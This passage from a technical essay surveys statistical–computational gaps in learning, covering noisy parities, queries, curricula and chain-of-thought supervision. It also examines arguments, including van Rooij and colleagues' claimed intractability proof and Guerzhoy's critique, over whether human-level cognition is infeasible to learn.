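For σ(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, β is 2. With d = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, the formulas imply that 100,000 examples suffice in principle and that a fast learner needs 10 million, ignoring constants. The ratio between these numbers grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though the function is not fine-tuned in the way that $z^2e^{-z^2}$ is. Without noise, both numbers would be proportional to d with moderate constants. A β above 2 is again unusual, and Defilippis and colleagues checked that no polynomial of degree below 20 has one.

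The same exponent β matters when there is hardly any noise but the rule has many parts. Let the label be the sum of the same function applied to p different hidden directions, scaled by 1/√p. Each direction contributes 1/p of the total variance, and while a learner is looking for one direction, the other unlearned directions act as noise. So 1/p takes the place of λ. Telling the directions apart takes on the order of p·d examples in principle, which is also the number of unknowns. For functions with σ(z) = σ(−z), the fast method that Defilippis and colleagues analyse needs on the order of $p^{\beta}d$. With 100 directions in 1,000 dimensions and β = 2, that is on the order of 100,000 examples in principle and 10 million for the fast method.

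The fast method is message passing, which is optimal among a wide class of iterative algorithms. Slower polynomial-time algorithms beat it on planted clique and tensor PCA, so the gap in learning from examples could also be narrower than these formulas suggest. The formulas also apply only to unstructured Gaussian inputs.

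## How richer data can make a hard learning problem easy

The learners in the previous section received only random inputs and their labels. A gap depends on the form of the data as well as the problem, so the same hidden rule can be hard to find from one kind of data and easy to find from another. One example is the parity of six hidden positions among 100. If some labels are wrong, no known method for learning from random examples is much faster than searching the 1.2 billion possible sets of positions. The search becomes short if the learner may choose the inputs, if the data include unusually simple examples, if each example shows intermediate results, or if someone gives a good hint.

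### Choosing the questions

Suppose the learner can pick any input and ask for its label, which theorists call a membership query. Without noise, 100 queries are enough. The learner asks about each input with a single 1 and 99 zeros, and the label is odd exactly when the 1 is in one of the hidden positions.

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) describes a fast method by Hofmeister that learns parities on at most d of n positions with far fewer questions, on the order of d log n, all fixed in advance. Error-correcting codes make this possible. A standard code that corrects up to six wrong bits in a string of up to 127 uses 42 checks, each of which gives the parity of a fixed set of positions. To learn a parity on at most six positions, the learner asks about 42 inputs, one for each check, with ones exactly at the positions in that check. The code's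 decoder then uses the answers to find the hidden positions as if they were errors. About 40 random examples also determine the hidden positions, so the chosen examples contain hardly more information, but a fast algorithm can use them.

Even if 10% of labels are wrong, the learner can test a position by asking for the labels of a random input and the same input with that bit flipped. *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (2019) points out that this makes noisy parity trivial. Without errors, the two labels differ exactly when the flipped position is one of the six hidden ones. The comparison is right 82% of the time, since it fails only when exactly one label is wrong. With 25 such pairs for each position and a majority vote, 5,000 questions identify all six positions with about a 1% chance of a mistake. When the learner has only random noisy examples of a parity on any subset of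 k bits, *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives an algorithm that takes $2^{O(k/\log k)}$ steps, only slightly better than exponential.

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin solved a harder version, in which the labels agree with a parity on only slightly more than half of all inputs and the errors can fall anywhere. Their algorithm works through the positions one at a time. After j positions, a partial guess specifies which of them belong to the hidden set. The weight of a partial guess is the sum of the squared correlations between the labels and every parity function that fits it. By the same argument that limits statistical queries, at most 1/θ² partial guesses can have a weight of θ² or more. The algorithm discards the rest and extends the remaining guesses by one position. With 10% noise, the correlation with the true parity is 0.8 and its square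 is 0.64, so only one partial guess at a time can have a weight above one half, and 200 estimates are enough to find the hidden set.

Each estimate uses pairs of inputs that agree on all the remaining positions and are otherwise random. A learner who chooses the inputs can construct such pairs. In random data, two examples agree on 50 given positions with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so such pairs almost never occur. Galbraith, Laity and Shani (2016) report in *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* that nobody knows an efficient general method for inputs the learner cannot choose, and that researchers conjecture there is none. With chosen inputs, the version in *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) needs on the order of n log n questions when θ and the chance of failure are fixed.

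Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour used the same idea to learn decision trees, which classify an input by testing one bit after another. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the key fact is that the absolute values of the correlations between a tree with s leaves and all parity functions add up to at most s. A short list of parities therefore approximates the tree.

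These methods require someone who can label any input, including ones that never arise naturally. Galbraith and colleagues stress that this requirement restricts the method's uses in cryptography. Being able to choose inputs also doesn't always help. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to stay unpredictable even to an attacker who chooses the inputs. *Finding Skewed Subcubes* describes another kind of case, in which the learner can ask how often any given example occurs in a collection of a few hundred noisy examples of a parity. The answer for any example outside the collection is "never", so the learner has only the original random examples.

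### Easier examples first

Sometimes the data already contain examples that resemble good questions. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, write the bits as +1 and −1, so the label is the product of the hidden bits. Most of their inputs are uniformly random, but a small fraction are sparse, with nearly all bits equal to +1. In most of their experiments, each bit of a sparse input is −1 with probability 1%. Curriculum learning presents simpler examples before harder ones, and their curriculum starts with the sparse inputs.

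With six hidden positions among 100, a thousand sparse examples contain about ten in which a given bit is −1. The label is −1 in about 95% of those examples if the bit is hidden and about 6% if it isn't, so counting those labels for each bit reveals the hidden positions. With uniformly random inputs, the single neuron in the previous section needed about three billion examples before the hidden bits stood out from the noise.

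Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained on the sparse examples first can learn any parity of a fixed number of bits among d in about d steps, up to logarithmic factors. If only about one example in d⁴ is sparse and the parity has at least six bits, a fully connected network of similar size that sees the data in random order needs about d² steps. The second result assumes large batches and added gradient noise, and nobody has proved the same for ordinary SGD. Both step counts are polynomial in d, so the theorem proves that order matters but doesn't show an infeasible problem becoming feasible.

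The learner can sort the examples without a teacher by counting the −1s in each. Doing this for 10 million inputs of 100 bits took less than a second on average. But the data must contain sparse inputs. If one example in a million is sparse, the learner has to go through about a million examples to find each one, so the curriculum reduces training steps but requires more data.

The experiments used a network with four hidden layers and a parity of five bits among 100. With very few sparse examples, training in random order needed about a million examples, which is also enough when no inputs are sparse. The curriculum saved the most data when 1% of the inputs were sparse. In a separate comparison, random order needed more data as the parity involved more bits, while with the curriculum 100,000 examples were enough for every parity the researchers tried.

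The benefit shrank or disappeared in several cases. When half of the inputs were sparse, starting with them slowed training. Sorting made no difference when the "sparse" inputs had almost as many −1s as the others, and it hardly helped when the label was the average of a two-bit parity and a six-bit parity containing the same two bits. When the target combined a five-bit parity with a half-weight parity of six other bits, the curriculum sped up learning only for the five-bit part. Abbe and colleagues suggest that their method mostly helps with the part of a rule that involves the fewest bits.

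### Showing partial results

Suppose each example also includes running results: the first hidden bit, the parity of the first two, the parity of the first three, and so on up to the label. The first result equals one of the 100 input bits, so the learner compares it with each of them. Each later result differs from the one before it exactly when the next hidden bit is 1, so finding that bit takes at most 100 more comparisons. The search takes about 600 tests instead of 1.2 billion. Twenty noise-free examples are enough, because a wrong position matches all of them with a probability of about one in a million.

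Even a few partial results shorten the search considerably:

| Partial results shown with the label | Candidates to check |
|---|---|
| None | 1,192,052,400 |
| Parity of the first three hidden bits | 309,140 |
| Parities of the first two and the first four | 14,263 |
| All five | 585 |

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved a version of this for neural networks. Their rule is the parity of d/2 hidden bits among d. The intermediate labels form a tree, with the parities of pairs of hidden bits first, then of groups of four, and so on. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict each label from the input and the earlier labels. It learns the rule in a number of updates that is polynomial in d. Without the intermediate labels, full gradient descent needs exponentially many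 updates. (Gaussian elimination would solve the noise-free problem either way, so this gap applies to a training method and not to all algorithms.)

During training, the network is given the correct earlier labels, but afterwards it has to rely on its own. One wrong intermediate result can make the final answer wrong, so the overall error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. With 32 bits and a hidden subset of 16, there are 15 steps, so an error rate of 0.1% per step means at most 1.5% overall. Wies and colleagues tested a transformer on a problem of this size. It learned nothing in more than two million training steps without intermediate labels, but learned the task easily with them.

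The theorem extends to every function computable in polynomial time. Such a function has a circuit of polynomially many simple gates, and the intermediate labels are the outputs of all the gates. Each output depends on only a few earlier ones, so each step is easy to learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned quickly by any method from inputs and final answers alone.

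Whoever supplies the labels must carry out the whole computation on every training example. For a parity, that person could instead name the six positions. Intermediate steps are more valuable when somebody can perform a task but cannot state the rule behind it. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of intermediate labels could give a similar exponential advantage. It could not for a learner that relies on exhaustive search, because some stretch between two labels would still contain a fixed fraction of the hidden bits.

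### Learning from chains of thought

Language models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. They can be trained on the answers alone or on the steps as well. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares this to learning mathematics from a master, who may reveal only the answers or also how to reach them. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models both kinds of training formally. In its model, a fixed but unknown rule reads a string and appends one symbol, and after T repetitions the last symbol is the answer. The learner sees either the whole chain or only the input and the answer.

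In the simplest case, each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold, and the answer is the last of T new bits. For d = 100 and T = 1,000, about 10,000 input–answer pairs are enough in principle to learn the rule well, ignoring constants and the dependence on accuracy. But no polynomial-time algorithm can learn it from such pairs, assuming that certain small circuits are hard to learn, which follows from the security of RSA encryption. If the data also show the whole chain of new bits, about 1,000 examples are enough. Each step of a chain gives a linear inequality that the unknown weights must satisfy, and linear programming quickly finds weights that satisfy all of them, so the statistical–computational gap disappears.

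Joshi and colleagues also constructed a class of rules that can imitate any program. They represent a program as a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. A table gives the new state, the symbol to write and the movement for each combination of current state and symbol read. A machine with 100 states and three symbols has 300 entries. If the chain records the state, the written symbol and the movement at every step, the learner can copy the entries it sees into its own table. The number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the table and doesn't depend on the running time. This works because the record includes everything the next step depends on, which a person's written explanation may not.

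The chain doesn't help if single steps are hard to learn. For instance, if each new symbol were a noisy parity of all the earlier ones, a longer chain would only supply more examples of a hard problem. Joshi and colleagues also assume that one deterministic rule generates every step. If each step had its own rule, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to T. They leave open how many full chains a learner needs if it has unlimited input–answer pairs.

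Researchers have since asked whether long chains require more examples than short ones. The bound of Joshi and colleagues contains a factor of log T. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes this factor for some classes of rules, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that earlier work had removed it for a wider set, but with a larger factor elsewhere. For random steps, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) limits the number of examples needed with a simple argument. The learner picks one random step from each chain, which turns the chains into ordinary single-step examples, so learning a chain of M steps to within an error of ε takes no more examples than learning single steps to within ε/M. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter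 standard, which counts a whole chain as wrong if any symbol in it is wrong.

A learner may not need to see every intermediate step. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a process that updates a state with each new input symbol, such as a counter that keeps a running total modulo 7. The learner wants to predict the state after T symbols, and it may ask for the state at any point. If it asks for the state after every symbol, it needs on the order of d·T labels, where d measures the complexity of the possible rules.

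The learner can use fewer labels by learning stretches of √T symbols and joining the results. For T = 1,000,000, that means 1,000 stretches of 1,000 symbols. The combined prediction is right at least three quarters of the time if each stretch has an error of at most 1 in 4,000. To reach that error, the learner trains several models, each concentrating on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote. Ignoring logarithms, the number of labels falls to about d·√T, which in this example is a drop from a million times d to a thousand times d. Dividing the stretches repeatedly reduces it below any fixed power of T.

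This count includes a question about the millionth state as one label, even if answering it requires computing all the earlier states. Rajaraman and colleagues defend this by pointing out that for modular arithmetic and similar tasks, a parallel computer can reach a late state much faster than by working step by step.

### Hints and prior knowledge

A hint reduces the number of candidates directly. Naming one of the six hidden positions cuts the 1.2 billion possible sets to about 71.5 million, and naming three cuts them to 147,440. Ruling out ten positions only roughly halves the original number.

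A short hint cannot make an infeasible problem feasible, because a learner without the hint could run the fast method with every possible hint and test the resulting rules on fresh examples. A hint of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so if b is a constant times log n, this takes only polynomially many runs. A hint that closes a gap must therefore be longer than any constant times log n. For example, log₂ n members of a planted clique are enough to find the rest, and listing them takes about (log₂ n)² bits.

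A long hint does not necessarily make a problem easy. In secret leakage planted clique, a hint of about 700 bits apparently leaves the clique as hard to find as before. The intermediate results in the parity example total 100 bits, five for each of 20 examples. That is more than the 30 bits needed to name the hidden set, but the results help because each one lets the learner do a small part of the search separately.

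A learner can check a hint without trusting its source. To test a claimed set of six positions against data with 10% noise, 100 fresh examples are plenty. When the labels correlate with several parities, it is harder to notice if the helper has left some out. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) shows how the learner can estimate the sizes of all the large correlations without identifying the parities, using a number of questions that doesn't depend on n. The learner then asks the helper, who does the computationally heavy search, to name the parities, and measures the correlation of each.

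Prior knowledge can also be a model that already solves short problems moderately well. Rajaraman and colleagues study this case with a verifier that reports only whether a proposed state is right. Suppose the model solves a 10-step block half the time, and the task has 1,000 steps. The chance that it gets all 100 blocks right in one attempt is about 1 in 10³⁰. If the verifier checks the state after each block, the model needs two attempts per block on average, or about 200 for the whole task. Training on the correct solutions can then extend the model's ability to longer problems. The number of calls to the verifier depends on how often the model solves short blocks, not on its chance of solving the whole task in one attempt.

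The method assumes a verifier that can check partial problems as well as complete ones. If the verifier checked only the final state, a learner that retried the whole task would need about 10³⁰ attempts. The starting model must also have some chance of solving every short block. If it never solved one kind of block, repeated attempts would produce no correct examples of that kind to learn from.

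## The argument that human-level cognition lies behind such a gap

The record of human behaviour mixes several of these kinds of data, including bare questions and answers, worked solutions, easy examples written for beginners, and replies to questions that somebody chose to ask. The claim that human-level cognition lies behind a statistical–computational gap means that data like these determine how to build a system with human abilities, but no feasible procedure can work it out from them. This claim has two readings, which need different evidence.

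### Imitating people or matching them

In the imitation reading, a learner receives samples of what people do in various situations and must produce a program that behaves as they do. In the competence reading, it may produce any program that performs as well as people, including one found by trial and error or one with a design unlike the brain's. A chess program that matches people only has to win games, while one that imitates them also has to make the mistakes that players of a given strength make.

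In both readings, the data must be sufficient in principle and every feasible learner must fail. For imitation, we can roughly estimate how much data is sufficient. If some program of K bits reproduces the behaviour, there are about 2ᴷ candidates, and the standard bound for a learner with unlimited time gives about 0.7K/ε examples for an error rate of ε. For a program of ten billion bits and an error rate of 1%, that is about 700 billion examples. The estimate assumes that new situations come from the same source as the examples and that the record contains whatever the behaviour depends on. If people act on experiences that nobody wrote down, the data lack the necessary information, and more computation would not help.

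If the goal is competence, the data serve as a test for candidate programs. A searcher with unlimited computation could run every program up to some length and keep one that passes, so the data are sufficient if only competent programs pass. For a gap to exist, a searcher with a feasible amount of computation must be unable to find any passing program, including those that do not resemble a person.

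If a program imitated people closely enough in every demanding situation, it would also match them. So if matching people is infeasible, imitating them that closely is infeasible too, but matching them could be feasible even if such close imitation is not. The imitation would have to be very close, because a program that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

To claim a gap is to accept that a fast program with human abilities exists and deny only that a feasible learner can find it. Many well-known objections to AI make a different claim. Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that the mind does something no ordinary computer can do. Jerry Fodor argued that a mind has to solve the frame problem, working out which of its beliefs bear on a new situation, and that this is intractable in general. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments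 for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such objections by the kind of limit they invoke and finds that surprisingly many are about learning. For example, Yann LeCun argues that language models lack models of the world. Large enough networks can represent such models in principle, so the question is whether training on text finds them.

### Learnability arguments about language

Researchers have debated a version of this question about children's language since the 1960s. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner who hears only correct sentences can eventually settle on the right language. Suppose the possible languages are {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, plus the infinite language that contains every string of a's. If a learner can identify every finite language, a teacher can say "a" until the learner settles on {a}, then add "aa" until it settles on {a, aa}, and so on forever. Every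 sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never identifies that language.

Gold's theorem shows that the data are insufficient, at least when an adversary chooses their order. Gold put no limit on the learner's computing time, so the theorem does not describe a statistical–computational gap. Some linguists took it as support for the view that children are born knowing much of grammar.

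In 2007, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi removed the adversary and assumed that a computable random process produces the sentences. They analysed an ideal learner based on a method of Ray Solomonoff's. This learner considers every program that could have produced the text so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. When the text is written in bits, the learner's error on each bit is the difference between its predicted probability and the true one. The expected sum of the squared errors over the whole text is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the language. If that program is a million bits long, the sum is at most about 350,000, so over a billion bits of text the typical error is at most about two percentage points.

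The ideal learner doesn't need anyone to point out ungrammatical sentences, so the data can be sufficient in principle. But no computer can carry out the method exactly, because computers cannot determine in general which programs would eventually produce an output. Even a version restricted to programs of 1,000 bits would have about 10³⁰¹ candidates. Chater and Vitányi establish the statistical half of a gap claim for language, but leave open whether an efficient algorithm could learn from the same data.

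Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin argue in *Linguistic Nativism and the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2011) that the serious difficulty in language learning is computational. They could draw on results such as Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant's proof that a fast method for learning every finite automaton from random examples would break RSA encryption. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and most linguists think human grammar is too complex for one to capture.

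Clark and Lappin took the hardness results as help in showing which classes of languages are too broad, not as proof that language is out of reach. Children learn natural languages, so these must belong to some class that a fast learner can handle. Clark and Rémi Eyraud had already found one class whose grammars can be identified in polynomial time, in which any two phrases that share one context share all contexts. A learner that hears "the cat slept" and "the dog slept" can then exchange "cat" and "dog" everywhere. English does not fit exactly, because "a teacher" and "asleep" can both follow "Tom is", but only "a teacher" can precede "called". Later work relaxed the condition.

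A hardness result for a broad class is little evidence of how hard any particular member is to learn. The most prominent attempt to prove that human cognition is infeasible to learn depends on an inference from the class to a particular member.

### A claimed proof of intractability

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so some program produces human behaviour, and ask how hard it is to find a program that behaves similarly. A fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw error-free samples that each pair a situation with a behaviour, and may use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

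Situations and behaviours are strings of bits, and the samples come from a distribution called $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose a person might show h of the M possible behaviours in each situation, so a blind guess is acceptable with probability h/M. The engineer has to find a program of at most K bits whose behaviour in a random situation is acceptable with a probability of at least

$$\frac{h}{M}+\varepsilon(n),$$

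where n is the maximum length of a situation in bits. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, as long as it stays above $1/n^d$ for some fixed d. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, beating blind guessing by one in a million would be enough. The engineer may also fail on most attempts, because the probability of success only has to satisfy a similar condition.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input is a size limit k and a way of drawing samples, each an n-bit string with a label of 0 or 1. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to decide which.

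Suppose a fast method solved Dr. Ingenia's problem. We could give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K = k. We would then test the program it returns on fresh samples, and repeat the procedure several times. We would answer "perfect" if any returned program clearly beat guessing, and "chance" otherwise. The method would therefore let us solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which contradicts the common belief that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

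Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will always show that they behave very differently from people. They extend the conclusion to individual capacities such as language and reasoning, partly because engineers with fast methods for learning and combining these capacities would have a fast method for learning all of cognition.

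### The assumed distribution

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the argument uses $\mathcal{D}$ in two senses. It introduces $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof $\mathcal{D}$ is any distribution that can be sampled quickly, including those that Hirahara's reduction builds to encode NP-hard problems. A learner that works on human behaviour might well fail on these, so it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If the learner has to succeed on every distribution, the theorem holds, but it then concerns learning arbitrary functions, which theorists have known to be infeasible since the 1980s.

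The theorem implies that every fast learner fails on some distribution, which may differ from learner to learner. The conclusion about cognition requires that every fast learner fail on the same distribution, that of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy also notes that the proof would work just as well with "image recognition in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs, in place of human-level cognition. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to sort those photographs into 1,000 categories with about 60% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for blind guessing. The proof assumes only that situations can grow longer, which is also true of photographs. It doesn't use a difference that van Rooij and colleagues could raise, which is that photographs form a narrow domain whereas human cognition handles an unlimited range of situations.

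The theorem also sets a low standard of success, since a program only has to beat blind guessing by a certain margin. Suppose behaviours are replies of up to 100 characters, or 800 bits. Even if a situation allowed 10⁴⁰ acceptable replies, a random string would be one of them with a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰. A program that always replied "Could you say that again?" would give a plausible human reply in perhaps one situation in a thousand, which beats blind guessing by far more than the theorem requires. The formal task is therefore trivial with real human behaviour. Human-like behaviour in any serious sense may still be hard to learn, but that hardness would have to come from a stricter standard and from facts about people, and the theorem uses neither.

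The proof also depends on the limit on the program's length. In the "chance" case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of up to k bits beats guessing, but a longer one might. If the engineer could use a longer program, the test might no longer distinguish the two cases, so K must equal k. Van Rooij and colleagues treat K as memory, which an engineer can buy more of. If learners may output programs of any polynomial length, a broad class of reductions from NP-hard problems to learning cannot exist unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

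The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues also differs from the gap results for planted clique, sparse PCA and halfspaces, which specify how the data arise and compare two thresholds. The theorem doesn't involve sample size. In the "perfect" case, a learner with unlimited computation could find a good program from roughly k/ε samples, so one could describe the result as an unbounded gap. But it would be a gap for the worst distributions in an enormous family. The proof was supposed to settle whether human behaviour is among those distributions, or even resembles them.

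### Attempts to repair the argument

A natural reply is that human behaviour includes nearly everything, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Van Rooij and colleagues mention this ability. If the samples contain the inputs and outputs of arbitrary algorithms, some of those algorithms will be infeasible to learn.

Guerzhoy considers this repair and gives several reasons to doubt it. People's working memory is small, so they write down intermediate steps, and learning may become much easier if the data include those steps. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms, since most of the ones they use already exist in textbooks or as computer code, which a learner could also read. And if the steps are missing, the hard cases may be uninteresting. His example is a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the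 message and never reused. Nobody could learn to predict the encrypted messages, but this has no bearing on whether a machine can think.

The one-time pad does not create a gap either, because without the key the data contain no information about the next encrypted message. A modern cipher with a short key would create one. Suppose somebody encrypts messages by hand using AES, a widely used cipher, with a secret 128-bit key. Two known blocks of text and their encryptions almost certainly determine the key, so a learner with unlimited computation could find it by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but no known feasible method can. The imitation reading is therefore almost certainly true of a small part of human behaviour. The example does not support the competence reading, because a system can be as capable as a person without knowing that person's secret key. A proof that human-level cognition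 lies behind a gap would have to show that general competence requires something that is infeasible to learn.

Another possible repair starts from the difficulty of the tasks that people perform, such as planning or scheduling, many of which are NP-hard in general. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) shows why this difficulty may not carry over to data about the tasks. If NP differs from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check, then any fast process that generates correctly labelled examples of an NP-hard yes-or-no task produces examples of an easier task, because the random choices that produced each example also prove its label. Human brains do a limited amount of work per answer, so the examples that people can label reliably probably exclude many of the hardest cases. The easier task can still be hard to learn, though. For example,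 pseudorandom functions are infeasible to learn even though a fast process can generate their outputs.

*Computational complexity for hype immunity* (van Rooij, September 2026) draws on her earlier work to clarify concepts she considers useful against exaggerated claims about AI. She defines an algorithm for a function as a finite procedure that transforms any input into the required output. Applied to learning, "any input" means any distribution, and the 2024 theorem is about learners in this strict sense. An engineer needs only a method that works on the data people produce. Guerzhoy makes this point in terms of inductive bias. A convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, learns photographs well because its built-in assumptions suit them. Nobody has proved that there is no bias that suits human cognition, and one might exist even if a search without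 any bias would be hopeless.

### A stronger case for a gap

The best argument for a gap is that people's behaviour is the end result of a long computation in the brain, most of which leaves no trace in the data. This argument does not depend on NP-hardness. Joshi and colleagues proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no fast learner can find a repeated threshold rule from its inputs and final answers alone, although the rule is easy to learn from the full chain of steps. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which are often modelled as threshold units. Written explanations reveal some steps, but people cannot report how they recognise a face or choose their next word.

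Some abilities may also give no reward until several parts work together. A parity of hidden bits is the extreme case. If general reasoning depended on such a combination, gradual training would get no signal, and a learner would have to guess the whole combination. Imitation would help only if the data showed the parts separately.

This argument shows that a gap is possible, but not that human-level cognition lies behind one, because computations with many hidden steps can also be easy to learn. Polynomials in a few hidden directions, for example, are easy because simple averages reveal the directions. To support the claim about cognition, we would need evidence from minds and trained systems that cognition is closer to parity than to such polynomials.

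### How far the analogy with planted problems holds

The planted clique problem provides the best evidence that statistical–computational gaps exist, so the strength of the argument depends largely on whether learning human-level cognition resembles finding a planted clique.

Theorists can define the hardness of planted clique as failure on typical graphs because they know the random process that generates the graphs. Nobody has a comparable description of how human behaviour is generated. There is also only one human species to study, and for any single fixed target, such as a clique at a fixed location, some fast program succeeds because the answer is already written into it. A hardness claim therefore has to cover a family of possible minds, with a probability for each, in which ours is typical. Without such a family, the claim that every feasible learner fails is false, even if nobody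 knows how to write the learner that succeeds.

Not knowing how the data is generated also weakens the usual predictions of hardness. A low-degree bound is strong evidence of hardness only when a short hidden rule is implausible, as in planted clique. A person's behaviour comes from genes, upbringing, language and a physical world with its own regularities, so nobody can rule out structure that a clever learner could exploit.

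Planted clique also differs from human data in its symmetry. The vertices of its graph are interchangeable, so a solver has no reason to start with any particular one. Human data have obvious starting points, such as short sentences and easy problems, and teachers have arranged many of them in order. Such data can make a hard learning problem much easier, as a small share of sparse inputs did for parities. Human data may still lack easy versions of the abilities that matter most, but a proof could not use symmetry to justify assuming this.

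The noise also differs from that in standard models, which randomise each edge or label independently. Human errors are correlated, and many people make the same mistake on the same arithmetic problem, so asking more people doesn't average it away. Other parts of the record, such as tested computer code and checked proofs, contain almost no noise, and methods that need exact data, such as Gaussian elimination, could work there. A common misconception is part of the target under the imitation reading, but under the competence reading the learner must see through it, perhaps by running the code or checking the proof.

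A planted clique is also a single exact answer, and small parts of it look like accidental cliques. By contrast, Van Rooij and colleagues accept that many programs could count as sufficiently human-like, and under the competence reading the number may be far larger. Having many acceptable answers doesn't by itself make a search easy, because they could all be rare and unlike anything a partial search would find, as the larger cliques in a purely random graph seem to be. It matters more whether a partial answer improves the learner's performance. Knowing half of a language's vocabulary improves it measurably, while knowing half of the variables in a hidden parity does not.

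Theorems about gaps describe what happens as the problem grows without limit, but a human brain has a fixed size. At any fixed size, "polynomial time" has no meaning, and a finite table could in principle store every answer. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes on Earth produced human-level language, anyone who derives its intractability from P ≠ NP must accept that an exponentially unlikely event happened. But a problem can be asymptotically hard and still be solved at a single size, so the argument depends on how large the evolutionary search was.

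A fixed size does not remove the barrier either. Suppose a developer can run 10²⁷ operations and needs a billion to test each candidate. That allows 10¹⁸ tests, enough to guess about 60 bits. If some necessary component consisted of 100 bits that gave no signal until all of them were right, the search would need about 10³⁹ operations. So a component could be infeasible to find even if it were tiny compared with the brain. The claim would then be about actual numbers of operations, as in cryptography, and theorems about growth rates would only be a guide to where such components might be found.

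For the same reason, the distinction between polynomial and super-polynomial gaps matters less in practice than in theory. If ten billion examples were enough in principle but a fast learner needed the square of that number, theorists would call the gap polynomial. Yet ten billion people supplying one example per second would take over 300 years to produce the data. By contrast, a quasi-polynomial search that takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps needs only about 69 billion steps when n is 64, which a computer could finish in minutes. Known gaps in learning natural function classes, such as halfspaces over sparse vectors, are often polynomial. A developer can cross such a gap by collecting more data, if enough of it exists.

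### What a rigorous version would have to specify

A theorem about a cognitive gap would first need a family of behaviour distributions (or, on the competence reading, of environments and tests), with a size parameter and a probability for each member. The family would have to be broad enough that the answer isn't built in and realistic enough that human cognition is a typical member. Guerzhoy regards describing human behaviour mathematically as the first obstacle to any repair, because nobody can prove a reduction to an undefined distribution.

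The theorem would also have to state what the learner receives, such as answers alone, answers with explanations, the chance to ask questions, or automatic checking of partial results. Each of these defines a different learning problem, and a gap in one may vanish in another. The standard of success has to be strict enough to exclude a program that always asks people to repeat themselves. For the competence reading, it must not require the learner to reproduce arbitrary human quirks.

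The argument would then have to establish two thresholds. The first is how much data is enough for a learner with unlimited computation, which the Solomonoff bound or a count of candidate programs could provide. The second requires showing that every fast learner fails with that much data, even if its output is much longer than the shortest suitable program. This can't be proved unconditionally at present, because if P equalled NP, a learner could quickly find a short, fast program that fits its data, and with enough examples such a program would also predict new cases well. The proof would therefore have to rely on an assumption, such as the hardness of planted clique or the security of a cipher, and use a reduction whose output looks like typical human behaviour. For sparse PCA, it took several attempts to find an average-case reduction that met the corresponding requirement for Gaussian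 data, and there the target was a known formula. To apply to actual machines, the theorem would also need explicit numbers at the size of a human mind.

Van Rooij and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt at this argument. They specified the form of the data, the standard of success and the hardness assumption. They did not specify a distribution that represents human behaviour, and they gave no sample sizes. According to Guerzhoy's survey, even the sceptical arguments that he can state precisely are far from proven. He attributes this mostly to undeveloped cognitive science and to worst-case results that don't carry over to average cases.

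Work on language has come closer to meeting these requirements, because formal grammars define precise families of languages to learn. Kearns and Valiant's result implies that broad families are computationally hard to learn if a cryptographic assumption holds, while Clark and Eyraud proved that a fast algorithm can learn narrower ones. Nobody has yet found a family that contains the natural languages, excludes most others, and has been proved either hard or easy to learn.

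## Evidence from evolution, children and trained models

Nobody has proved that human-level cognition is feasible or infeasible to learn. But evolution produced it, children develop it in about twenty years, and developers have trained models that reproduce parts of it, all with finite resources. What these successes imply about a gap depends on how much information each process had and how much it relied on luck.

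### What selection can build without luck

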